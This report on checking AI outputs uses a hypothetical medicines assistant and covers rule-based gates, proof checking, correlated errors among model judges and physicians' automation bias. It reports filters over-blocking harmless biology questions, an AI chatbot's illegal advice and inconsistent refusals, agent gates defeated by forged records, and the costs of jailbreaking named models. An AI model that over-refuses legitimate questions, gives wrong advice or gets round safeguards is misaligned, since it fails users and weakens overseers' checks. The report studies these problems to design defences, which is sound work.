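A claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that many such claims were supported by a different source, sometimes one that the search had found but the answer never cited. For ChatGPT, claims supported by these uncited sources scored 3.33 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for correctly cited claims. Claims without support in any source were less factual. The medicines assistant should therefore compare each claim with all the passages it retrieved. The software can correct the citation if another passage supports the claim, and should withhold the claim if none does.

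### When the sources have no answer

To handle missing answers, GOV.UK Chat's model first sorts messages into types, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that guidance can answer. It can ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question, and it gives a partial answer and points to the nearest relevant page when the guidance covers only part of a question.

An assistant can refuse too rarely or too often. Refusing too often is easier to overlook, because an accuracy figure that covers only the answers given leaves out refusals.

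New York City's MyCity chatbot failed in both ways. The city launched it in September 2023 to help business owners check local rules. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), reporters who tested it in 2024 found that it told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips and told landlords they could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers. It also said that businesses could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

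The city added disclaimers and changed some answers, but problems remained. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes a review by the city's own staff of 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, 23 of which it had failed to answer. When the auditors asked about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old", they got no useful answer, but "5 year old kid" produced a detailed one. The chatbot also refused to answer a question about business waste the first time it was asked, then answered it in full the second time.

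The city claimed that the chatbot was over 95% accurate, but the auditors objected that this figure excluded some of the questions people asked. Counting all the questions put accuracy between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. Of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August, 50 gave it a thumbs down. However, users had asked more than 2,200 questions, and people with complaints may be more likely to leave a rating. Mayor Zohran Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026, and by 4 February the city had taken it down.

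### The GOV.UK Chat trials

The British government tested its chatbot for longer before a public launch. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes the first live trial, to which the government invited 1,000 people. Nearly 70% of survey respondents found the answers useful, but experts judged them not accurate enough for an official site, and some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

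In the two public pilots that followed, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the website, and 641 people asked 2,670 in the government's app. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and that the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the accuracy figure applies to the answered questions, about 79 in every 100 in-scope questions got an accurate answer, 9 got an inaccurate one and 12 got none.

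The service's definition of accuracy is strict, and many of the "inaccurate" answers were merely incomplete. But the developers produced the accuracy figures themselves, using experts and automated tools. User satisfaction barely changed between the first trial (just under 65%) and the app pilot (64%). The pilot's survey had only 45 responses, and some users disliked the wait, which averaged 10.7 seconds. Even so, a service would be unwise to use satisfaction as a measure of accuracy.

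The government opened the chatbot to all app users in March 2026 but did not announce this until May, by which time the chatbot had handled more than 15,000 questions. The chatbot does not attempt to give advice, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

Models that answer from memory handle most questions about public services well and a few very badly. Majithia and colleagues tested 11 models without retrieval, using a collection of 22,066 questions and answers based on GOV.UK pages. They scored each response from 0 to 1, combining how many of its claims the official text supports with how much of that text it covers. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but an average of only 0.81, because a minority of its answers were very poor. Each of the 11 models declined to answer less than 2% of the time. The scores are approximate, because one language model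 wrote the questions and reference answers and another, quite small one marked the responses.

One of the models told a pregnant woman she could get a maternity grant in Scotland that is not available there, according to the Open Data Institute, which led the study. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots repeatedly over ten weeks and found the same kind of mistake. Many answers were reliable, but several models applied the rules of one UK nation to all four, and some presented outdated information as current. Retrieval prevents such errors only if each entry states where and to whom it applies and the assistant has enough information about the user to choose between entries.

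### Which questions go where

The medicines assistant's standing instructions limit the model to the supplied passages for every question. This is stricter than necessary when a mistake would not change what anyone takes. The service also cannot send every unsupported question to a pharmacist. If 12% of its 10,000 daily questions went unanswered, as in the GOV.UK pilot, pharmacists would have 1,200 more conversations a day, or 60 hours of work at three minutes each. The assistant should therefore ask for missing details before declining to answer. If the approved sources still have no answer and the risk is low, it can say so and suggest a local pharmacy. The dose check would still apply to every draft.

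| Question | What the assistant does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "What does 'anti-inflammatory' mean?" | Answers freely | The term is widely documented, and a small mistake would not change what anyone takes |
| "Can you turn my notes into a list of questions for my doctor?" | Answers freely | The user supplies the facts and can check the result |
| "How much paracetamol syrup can my daughter have?" | Asks for her age and the strength of the syrup, then answers only from the approved list | A pharmacist answers for the figure, and the model's memory would only add a source of error |
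| "Can I take this painkiller with my blood thinner?" | Answers only from the approved list, if an entry covers both medicines | The reply must keep every condition in the entry |
| "Is this medicine still recommended in pregnancy?" | Answers only from an entry that has not passed its expiry date, and otherwise passes the question to a pharmacist | The advice may have changed since the model's training |
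| A question about two uncommon medicines that no entry covers together | Passes it to a pharmacist | The model's memory is least reliable here, and the lack of a warning in the list does not mean the combination is safe |
| "Should I stop my tablets before my operation?" | Passes it to a pharmacist | The answer depends on the patient's history, which the list does not contain |
| "She's swallowed half the strip" | Passes it to a pharmacist at once, ahead of everything else in the queue | Any delay could cause serious harm |

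## Checking outputs and actions with rules, tests and proofs

Even when the medicines assistant takes every dose from the approved list, its model can copy the wrong line or drop a condition, so something has to check each draft before it goes out. Telling the model to double-check its own doses isn't an external check, because the model that produced the mistake would also be checking for it.

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) lists four conditions for checks on AI agents. The verdict must come from a component separate from the one that produced the work. It must be binding, so the model can't treat it as advice. Each check must cover one level of the specification, so that a failure shows where the fault arose. Retries must be limited, and a system that reaches the limit must decline to answer and report which check failed. The first two conditions make a check external. The dose check meets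 both, but it would stop being external if staff changed it to issue a warning that the model could ignore.

Afoud and Wu use the term "gate" for a check written as ordinary program logic. A gate takes almost no compute and always returns the same result for the same input, but it misses every mistake that its rule does not describe. A second model or a staff member can catch some of those mistakes, though both have weaknesses too.

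In a pilot, Afoud and Wu gave a small model questions that required four linked look-ups. Without checks, the agent answered in none of its ten runs, and each run ended only when it hit a limit on steps or text. With checks, it answered in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. Gates made eight of the nine corrections. The pilot used only five distinct questions, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that they could not separate the gates' effect from that of other controls on the loop.

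### Kinds of automatic check

Automatic checks differ in how much a pass rules out. This table runs roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

| Kind of check | Example in the medicines assistant | What can still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Format or range rule | Every dose has a number and a unit, and no single dose of paracetamol exceeds 1,000 mg | 900 mg is within the range but far too much for a child |
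| Database look-up | The dose is within the approved list's limit for the patient's age | The list or the recorded age |
| Executed test | Before each update, staff run the dose check on 500 invented messages with known answers | Any wording that is not among the 500 |
| Simulator | A program steps through a proposed 24-hour timetable and adds up the paracetamol from every product | Anything the simulator leaves out, such as a dose the child spits out |
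| Policy gate | A request for a repeat prescription goes ahead only if a valid prescription is on record | The request may be permitted but medically unwise |
| Machine-checked proof | A proof shows that the dose check never releases more than 240 mg for a patient recorded as four years old | Whether 240 mg is the right limit, and whether the child is four |

Rules and look-ups work best on items with an exact form. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system that helps assessors write reports on damaged medical devices. It checks that dates, identifiers and numbers in the draft have exactly the same values as in the source, so it accepts 03.11.2024 for 2024-11-03 but flags an identifier that doesn't match. For free text, it can only score how similar a statement is to the source. The system detected over 83% of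 hallucinated structured items and 72% of free-text fabrications.

It also checks the input before the model writes anything. For example, a damage narrative requires the device's category and either its type and serial number, or the party concerned and a description of the damage. The health service could use the same method to enforce its requirements for the patient's age and the product's strength, which no check on the draft alone could do.

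Tests and simulators depend on the people who write them. In Vaid's experiments, one test that expected a wrong value made every correct program fail. A simulator that adds up paracetamol doses is useful only if its author knew which cold remedies contain the drug.

A policy gate decides whether an action may take effect, not whether a statement is true. The medicines assistant would need one if the service let its model request repeat prescriptions. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, built such a gate for company agents. If any rule forbids an action, the gate denies it, even if other rules permit it. Otherwise, the gate sends the action to a person if a rule calls for review, required evidence is missing or no rule matches. It allows all other actions. The gate looks for the right type of evidence, so ten letters from a patient could not replace a valid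 prescription.

On 60,000 synthetic cases, the gate never allowed an action it should have stopped, but synthetic cases have clear answers. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also tried 150 cases based on EU and Austrian rules, and the two people who labelled them independently agreed on every one. On these cases, the rule-based gates were more cautious than the people, and a language model matched the people's decisions more closely than the gates did. A gate also relies on the records it reads. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) cites another gate for agents that stopped every unauthorised action in its tests when the records were genuine. When 10% of the confirmation records were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

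### The generate-and-check loop

A check becomes more useful if the system returns the fault to the model and lets it try again. For the medicines assistant, the loop would work like this:

1. Start with an empty list of faults and choose a limit on attempts.
2. Propose: give the model the question, the approved passages and the list of faults, and have it write a draft.
3. Test: run every check on the draft.
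4. If the draft passes every check, send it and stop.
5. If it fails, add the draft and the fault to the list, for example "10 ml contains 500 mg, and the limit is 240 mg".
6. If attempts remain, return to step 2. If not, send the question to a pharmacist with all the drafts and faults.

Suppose the father's question goes through this loop. After the first rejection, the model may propose 4.8 ml of the strong syrup, which contains exactly 240 mg and passes the check. The loop accepts the first draft that passes, so it would return this answer. The pharmacist told him to buy the standard syrup instead, because few parents can measure 4.8 ml at home and a full 5 ml spoon would exceed the limit.

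The limit on attempts matters for safety as well as cost. Suppose a check has a 10% chance of missing each wrong draft, independently of the others. If the model keeps producing wrong drafts, the chance that one gets through within five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

*Managing the Stochastic* (Thompson, 2025) tested a loop of this kind on three programming tasks with 13 small models. Among models that could follow instructions well enough to take part, success rates rose by up to 66 percentage points, and the loop used 1.2 to 2.1 times as much computation. Programming suits the method because a compiler or a failed test describes the fault precisely. The loop has much less information for correcting a reply that is merely misleading.

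*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), the best-known argument for the loop, began by claiming that models needed it. The paper reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 block-stacking problems, but none of the 600 with the names of the actions and objects disguised. Asking a model to criticise its own work could make its answers worse. In graph colouring, where linked points must have different colours, GPT-4 failed to recognise correct answers it had already found and replaced them with wrong ones.

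Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, in which the model suggests plans and outside critics test them. If the critics are sound, meaning they never pass an invalid plan, the system never outputs one. It still depends on the model to suggest a valid plan, as *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) also notes, because the critics can only choose among the plans they receive.

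Models that reason before answering can now solve many planning tasks, contrary to the claim that language models can't plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) introduced 360 new planning tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none of them and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planning program. Gemini solved only 14 fewer when the names in the tasks were disguised.

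The argument for an outside checker still holds despite this progress. Gemini left 115 tasks unsolved, and nothing in a language model guarantees that the plan it produces is valid. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL, a separate validator, and discarded those that failed. A better model makes the loop succeed more often but doesn't change what a pass establishes. Computing power also matters. The conventional planners ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds, while the models needed large clusters of specialised chips. Multiplying 10 ml by 50 mg per ml is likewise a job for an ordinary program, however good the model is at arithmetic.

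### Proof checking in mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case for external verification because mathematicians can state a claim exactly and check its proof without any facts about the outside world. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one in which a computer checks every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the program mathematicians most often use for this. The check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, so people can accept one from a model they don't trust.

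Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for most purposes. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. AI had written 13 million lines of Lean for it in 11 days.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the withdrawn ones did, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about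 Lean.

That contrast is weaker evidence for proof checking than it looks. All three withdrawals came from one error, and 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a random error would more likely than not have occurred in manuscripts without it. The better reason to trust proof checking is that Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, however plausible the surrounding text is, and a proof that depends on a wrong sign contains such a step.

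Readers still have to check what the Lean code proves. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Somebody also has to run the code. The blog's author ran out of memory when running the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and could confirm the result only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean itself has had at least one bug that affected its soundness.

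### What a proof leaves out

The Xena post shows how a specification can go wrong in two lines. A programmer writes in Lean that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well formed, although it can't be proved.

A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because its proof will succeed. "The assistant never sends a dose above the limit" is true of an assistant that never sends anything, and of one that tells every parent to give 1 mg. A useful specification would also have to require an adequate dose, and each added requirement may itself leave something out.

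Large specifications are hard for people to read. One statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The Xena post reports that, in November 2026, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. A health service that asked a model to write the rules for thousands of medicines would have a similar problem, because its pharmacists would need to read the rules before a proof about them was much use.

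Yin's August 2026 study shows how a sound checker can fail to help when errors occur before or after its checks. Yin built an agent that used a language model to split mathematical problems into parts, checked the parts with conventional algebra software and then combined the answers. The checker gave the right verdict in all 42 of its own test cases. On 20 full problems, however, the agent got 16, 15 and 13 right in three runs, while the same model working alone got all 20 right every time. The model sometimes split a problem wrongly, so the checker correctly verified answers to the wrong questions. In other cases, the agent introduced an error when it combined the answers, after the checks had finished.

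The test set was small and easy for the model, so the study doesn't show that checkers usually lower accuracy. But the same fault could easily occur in the medicines assistant. If a parent asks about two children and the software passes only one child's age to the dose check, the check will apply that child's limit to both doses and could approve an unsafe dose for the other child.

Yin also separates correctness from completeness. In one problem, the right answer was that a could be 0 or 2. The agent gave only 2, and the check passed it because it only substituted 2 back into the problem. The fix was to have the software find every solution itself and compare them with the agent's answer. The medicines assistant needs a similar change when it lists warnings. Looking up each warning in the draft confirms only that those warnings are genuine, so the check should also compare the draft with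 all the warnings in the entry to find any the model left out.

That comparison is only as complete as the list. Yin argues that no check can be complete for open questions about the world, such as what is wrong with a patient, because nobody can write down every possibility. A narrow check can still be useful. In a set of fictional medical cases, a simple rule that checked for missing laboratory results caught all three diagnoses the model had made too confidently, including one that a human reviewer had accepted.

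### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend mathematical guarantees to AI systems that act in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. The specification sets out which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that the system will violate it.

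The world model should cover every effect relevant to the specification, though it can leave out others, and it should err on the side of caution where possible. Suppose the specification is that no four-year-old may swallow more than 240 mg of paracetamol at once, and that in the world model parents pour up to 20% too much. The verifier can then prove that advising 200 mg is safe, because 200 mg × 1.2 = 240 mg.

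The proof is correct, but a father with the strong syrup who pours exactly 8.3 ml will give his daughter 415 mg. Adding the strong syrup to the world model fixes this, but if the assistant doesn't know which bottle a parent has, the largest volume it can guarantee to be safe is 4 ml, since 4 × 50 × 1.2 = 240. A child whose parents have the standard syrup would then get only 96 mg, less than half the proper dose. Asking parents about the label would be far better than making the guarantee cover both syrups, but the guarantee would then depend on parents reading the label correctly.

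The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is the Safeguarded AI programme, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run since 2024. It first aimed to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that the programme had cancelled a plan to fund specialised AI for this work because general models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities.

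By May 2026, the programme had moved the £18 million set aside for that plan into open-source tools for modelling and proof. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now starts with cybersecurity, and in late 2025 its leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. An American programme set a good precedent when its verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter that could carry a crew. A firewall handles data in defined formats, so engineers can specify far more of its surroundings than they could for a system that deals with everyday human behaviour.

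Critics doubt that the approach will extend much further. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative". They argue that preventing faults in a critical component requires a thorough understanding of how it works, which nobody has for current AI. They would rather surround AI with simpler guards, some of them conventional programs that engineers can verify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research area, but it says that world models such as sound abstractions of physical laws are still "challenging to construct".

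The two approaches also overlap. Ammann's plan includes systems in which a monitor checks the main controller and a backup can take over, with a guarantee for the whole arrangement. Bloomfield and Rushby's guards also need well-defined requirements to detect errors. A guard on a self-driving car may itself need AI to detect other vehicles. In the medicines assistant, the dose check can verify the multiplication, but something must first work out from a parent's message that "my little one" is four.

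Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Writing a specification is partly a political problem, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and to whom. The programme lists finding a legitimate way to make that choice as an open problem. For now, the health service can reasonably ask for a proof about its dose check. Proving that the whole assistant is safe would require a world model of its users, which the service has no reliable way to build.

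### Errors caught and false alarms

Most of the service's checks will have error rates instead of proofs. Suppose the dose check catches 90% of the 200 wrong drafts a day and mistakenly blocks 5% of the 9,800 correct ones, perhaps because it misreads "5 ml twice" as 10 ml. The 90% is a high estimate for one program, since many wrong drafts contain no dose.

| | Blocked by the check | Passed by the check | Total |
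|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Correct drafts | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The check greatly improves accuracy for users. Of the 9,330 drafts that pass, only 20 are wrong, or about 0.2%, compared with 2% before the check. But the pharmacists get 670 flags a day, and only 180 of them, or 27%, are real errors. At three minutes per flag, reviewing them takes 33.5 hours of work a day.

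With a better model, each flag would be less likely to mark a real error. If the model made only 100 errors a day, the check would catch 90 of them and block 495 correct drafts, so only 15% of the flags would be real. Reducing false alarms would make the flags more reliable. With the original model and a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, the check would catch as many errors as before, and 42% of its 425 flags would be real.

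The service could also let the model retry each flagged draft once before a pharmacist sees it. Suppose the retry clears 80% of the false alarms and corrects half of the 180 real errors. The other 90 drafts are still wrong, and the check misses 10% of them, so nine more wrong answers reach users. The pharmacists' queue falls from 670 to 179, but the number of wrong answers sent rises from 20 to 29. The service can get much of the benefit with less risk by allowing a retry only when the check can't read a dose, and sending every dose above the limit straight to a pharmacist.

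## Checking with second models and with people

Most of the 20 wrong answers that get past the dose check each day contain no dose. If a draft about a painkiller and a blood thinner leaves out "unless a doctor is monitoring the patient", a program can confirm that both medicines appear in the entry, but it can't reliably detect that the meaning has changed. According to Sigloch and Benzmüller, formal methods give definite answers but can't express most ordinary language, while methods that compare meanings can handle ordinary language but give only a degree of confidence.

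Something therefore has to use judgement, and the health service has three candidates:

| Checker | What it sees | What it should decide | Cost per draft | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the draft | The draft, the question and the passages | Whether to raise a doubt, never whether to release | One more call to the model | It repeats the misreading that caused the error |
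| A different model, or a trained filter | Whatever the designers pass to it | Whether to release, block or escalate | From about 1% extra computation for an efficient filter to a full call to another model | It shares the first model's errors, or blocks harmless questions |
| A pharmacist | The exchange and the passages, but not the patient or the bottle | Whether to release, rewrite or take over | About three minutes of work | She trusts the draft, stops expecting errors or runs out of time |

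### The model reviewing its own draft

The cheapest check is to send the draft back to the same model and ask it to look for mistakes. This can catch a slip, but a model that misread a condition the first time may well misread it again.

*Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models judge their own medical diagnoses. Two fairly small Qwen models worked through hospital records of patients with one of three abdominal diseases, and each then scored its own diagnoses. Using only its own knowledge, a model scored a right diagnosis higher than a wrong one 62% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Running each case 16 times and counting how often the model gave the same answer worked better (76% to 91%). This method worked less well for the harder diseases, because the model often repeated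 the same wrong diagnosis.

The figure rose to between 89% and 98% when the researchers supplied three clinical guidelines per case, had the model score each step against them and adjusted the scores using 100 cases with known answers. Much of the gain came from the text of the guidelines. The smaller model reached 86% with one detailed guideline, 76% with a short abstract of it and 63% with an empty placeholder. The medicines assistant should therefore give any reviewing model the approved entry and a narrow question, such as whether the draft keeps the words "unless a doctor is monitoring". Even then, a model reviewing its own draft should only be able to send it to another checker, because its approval is weak evidence.

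### Models that make the same mistakes

Even a second model from another company often makes the same errors as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on a leaderboard where each question had three wrong options. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected if they erred at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar errors. They studied 130 models with a measure that allows for the agreement two accurate models would reach by chance.

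Both studies also tested models as judges of other models. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It also underrates stronger models, whose correct answers it fails to recognise. In tests by Goel and colleagues, nine judges without an answer key gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

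Research on newer models has found similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered questions about Colombian law wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 15.

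Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the effect of shared errors as a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they count as *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) votes. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 when they judged whether one sentence followed from another, so they counted as about 2.2 votes. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Human annotators counted as between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three sets of questions. That comparison favours people, because Kohli took the majority choice of 100 annotators as the correct answer, but it gives some reason to include a person among the checkers.

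A service also cannot use pairwise tests to work out how often a whole group of models will fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of them, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. However, this is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a shared error. Chen also found that a varied group of models does better than repeated answers from one model of similar quality.

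### Two wrong answers or ten

The dose check leaves 20 wrong answers a day. Suppose the health service adds a second checker that catches 90% of errors. If it misses errors independently of the dose check, it will catch 18 of the 20 and leave 2. If it misses half of the errors that the dose check missed, it will leave 10.

Both results are compatible with the same advertised accuracy. A supplier will probably test the checker on all kinds of wrong drafts. Out of the 200 that the model produces each day, a 90% checker misses 20. Those could include 2 of the drafts that the dose check missed, or 10 of them, and the supplier's figure would be 90% either way. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If two checkers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

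share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If each checker misses 10% of errors, the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Out of 200 errors, both miss 2 (1%) if the correlation is zero and about 10 (5%) if it is 0.44. In the worst case, the second checker misses the same 20 errors as the first, and all 20 get through.

Choosing a checker from another company may lower the correlation without much reducing how often both models miss the same error. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models that judged whether statements were true, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36), but both models accepted the same false statement almost as often (8.9% of the time compared with 9.8%).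 With another way of reading the activations, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Individual pairs accepted the same false statement between 0.5% and 29% of the time, so the health service would learn far more from testing the pair it intends to use than from knowing which companies made the models. It should run that test on drafts that have already passed the dose check.

The second checker also needs independent access to the facts. If retrieval fetched the entry for slow-release tablets when the patient has standard ones, a checker given only that entry and the draft will find that they match. The checker needs the user's original words and a fresh search of the list.

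One of the paper's methods requires no labelled answers. The service sends the checker a statement and its opposite in separate calls, for example "the draft keeps every condition in the entry" and "the draft leaves out a condition in the entry". If the checker accepts both, its answers contradict each other, and the draft should go to a pharmacist. The method exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written verdicts, depending on the models and the data. It can't expose an error when the checker accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

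False alarms add to the pharmacists' work. Suppose the second checker catches 10 of the 20 remaining errors and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,310 correct drafts. The pharmacists then have 196 more flags to review, which takes nearly ten hours, or about an hour for each error caught. The dose check takes them only 11 minutes per error. An extra hour is obviously worth spending to catch a missed overdose but not a misspelt brand name, so the service should limit the second checker to the hazards on its list.

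### Filters against misuse

Developers use a more specialised second model, called a filter or classifier, to block dangerous requests. It is a smaller model trained to recognise prohibited content in what users type, in what the main model writes, or in both together. Because it looks only for prohibited content, it would miss a well-written reply that gives the wrong dose, so accuracy needs a separate check.

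Filters now require much less computation. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's earlier filters increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The newer version adds about 1% to computation. Its lightweight first stage examines every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, testers found no attack that produced answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

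At a rate of 0.05%, the medicines assistant would refuse 5 of its 10,000 daily questions, but an average over all of a company's customers is a poor guide to the rate for a service whose users ask only about medicines. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that the alternative to these filters was to delay its release by weeks or months. A revision in August cut the diversions by about 85%, which most helped people asking everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results. Toxicology remained restricted, which could affect a mother who asks how many tablets are dangerous.

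These refusals were part of a deliberate "safety margin", which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as a band of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Fable 5's score fell from 93% to 56% when outside testers counted the filter's refusals as failures, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. A health service should therefore test a model with the filters on, using its own users' questions.

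Protection also varies greatly between developers. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares the safeguards of four leading models against requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It estimates the cost of finding a single reusable attack that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every domain tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards failed for under $300. The testers found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

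The figures cover refusal training and monitoring as well as filters, and they assume a low-skilled attacker using FAR.AI's own tools. Experts found many more weaknesses in some of the models. FAR.AI describes the result as a floor, not proof that the two best models are secure. Still, all four models faced the same attacks, so differences in testing can't explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI adds that there are known defences against every weakness it found, so a public buyer can reasonably demand them.

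### Professionals given wrong advice

People can also check a model's output, but they can be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion in place of one's own judgement. They may follow wrong advice or overlook a problem that the machine did not flag. Professional training reduces this tendency but doesn't remove it.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested for automation bias in physicians using a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two groups, and each physician diagnosed six written cases. One group could consult ordinary recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The other group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After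 statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and were free to ignore the advice.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. Jabbour and colleagues made that comparison in an earlier American trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), which gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. Advice from a standard prediction model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the biased model did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

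Experience only partly protects people from following an AI system's wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

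In all three studies, the researchers planted far more errors than a good system makes, so the results show that wrong advice can mislead professionals, but not how often it does in ordinary work. A pharmacist with the approved entry beside the draft is more likely to catch an error than a physician with only a written case, but the physicians had no queue of work waiting.

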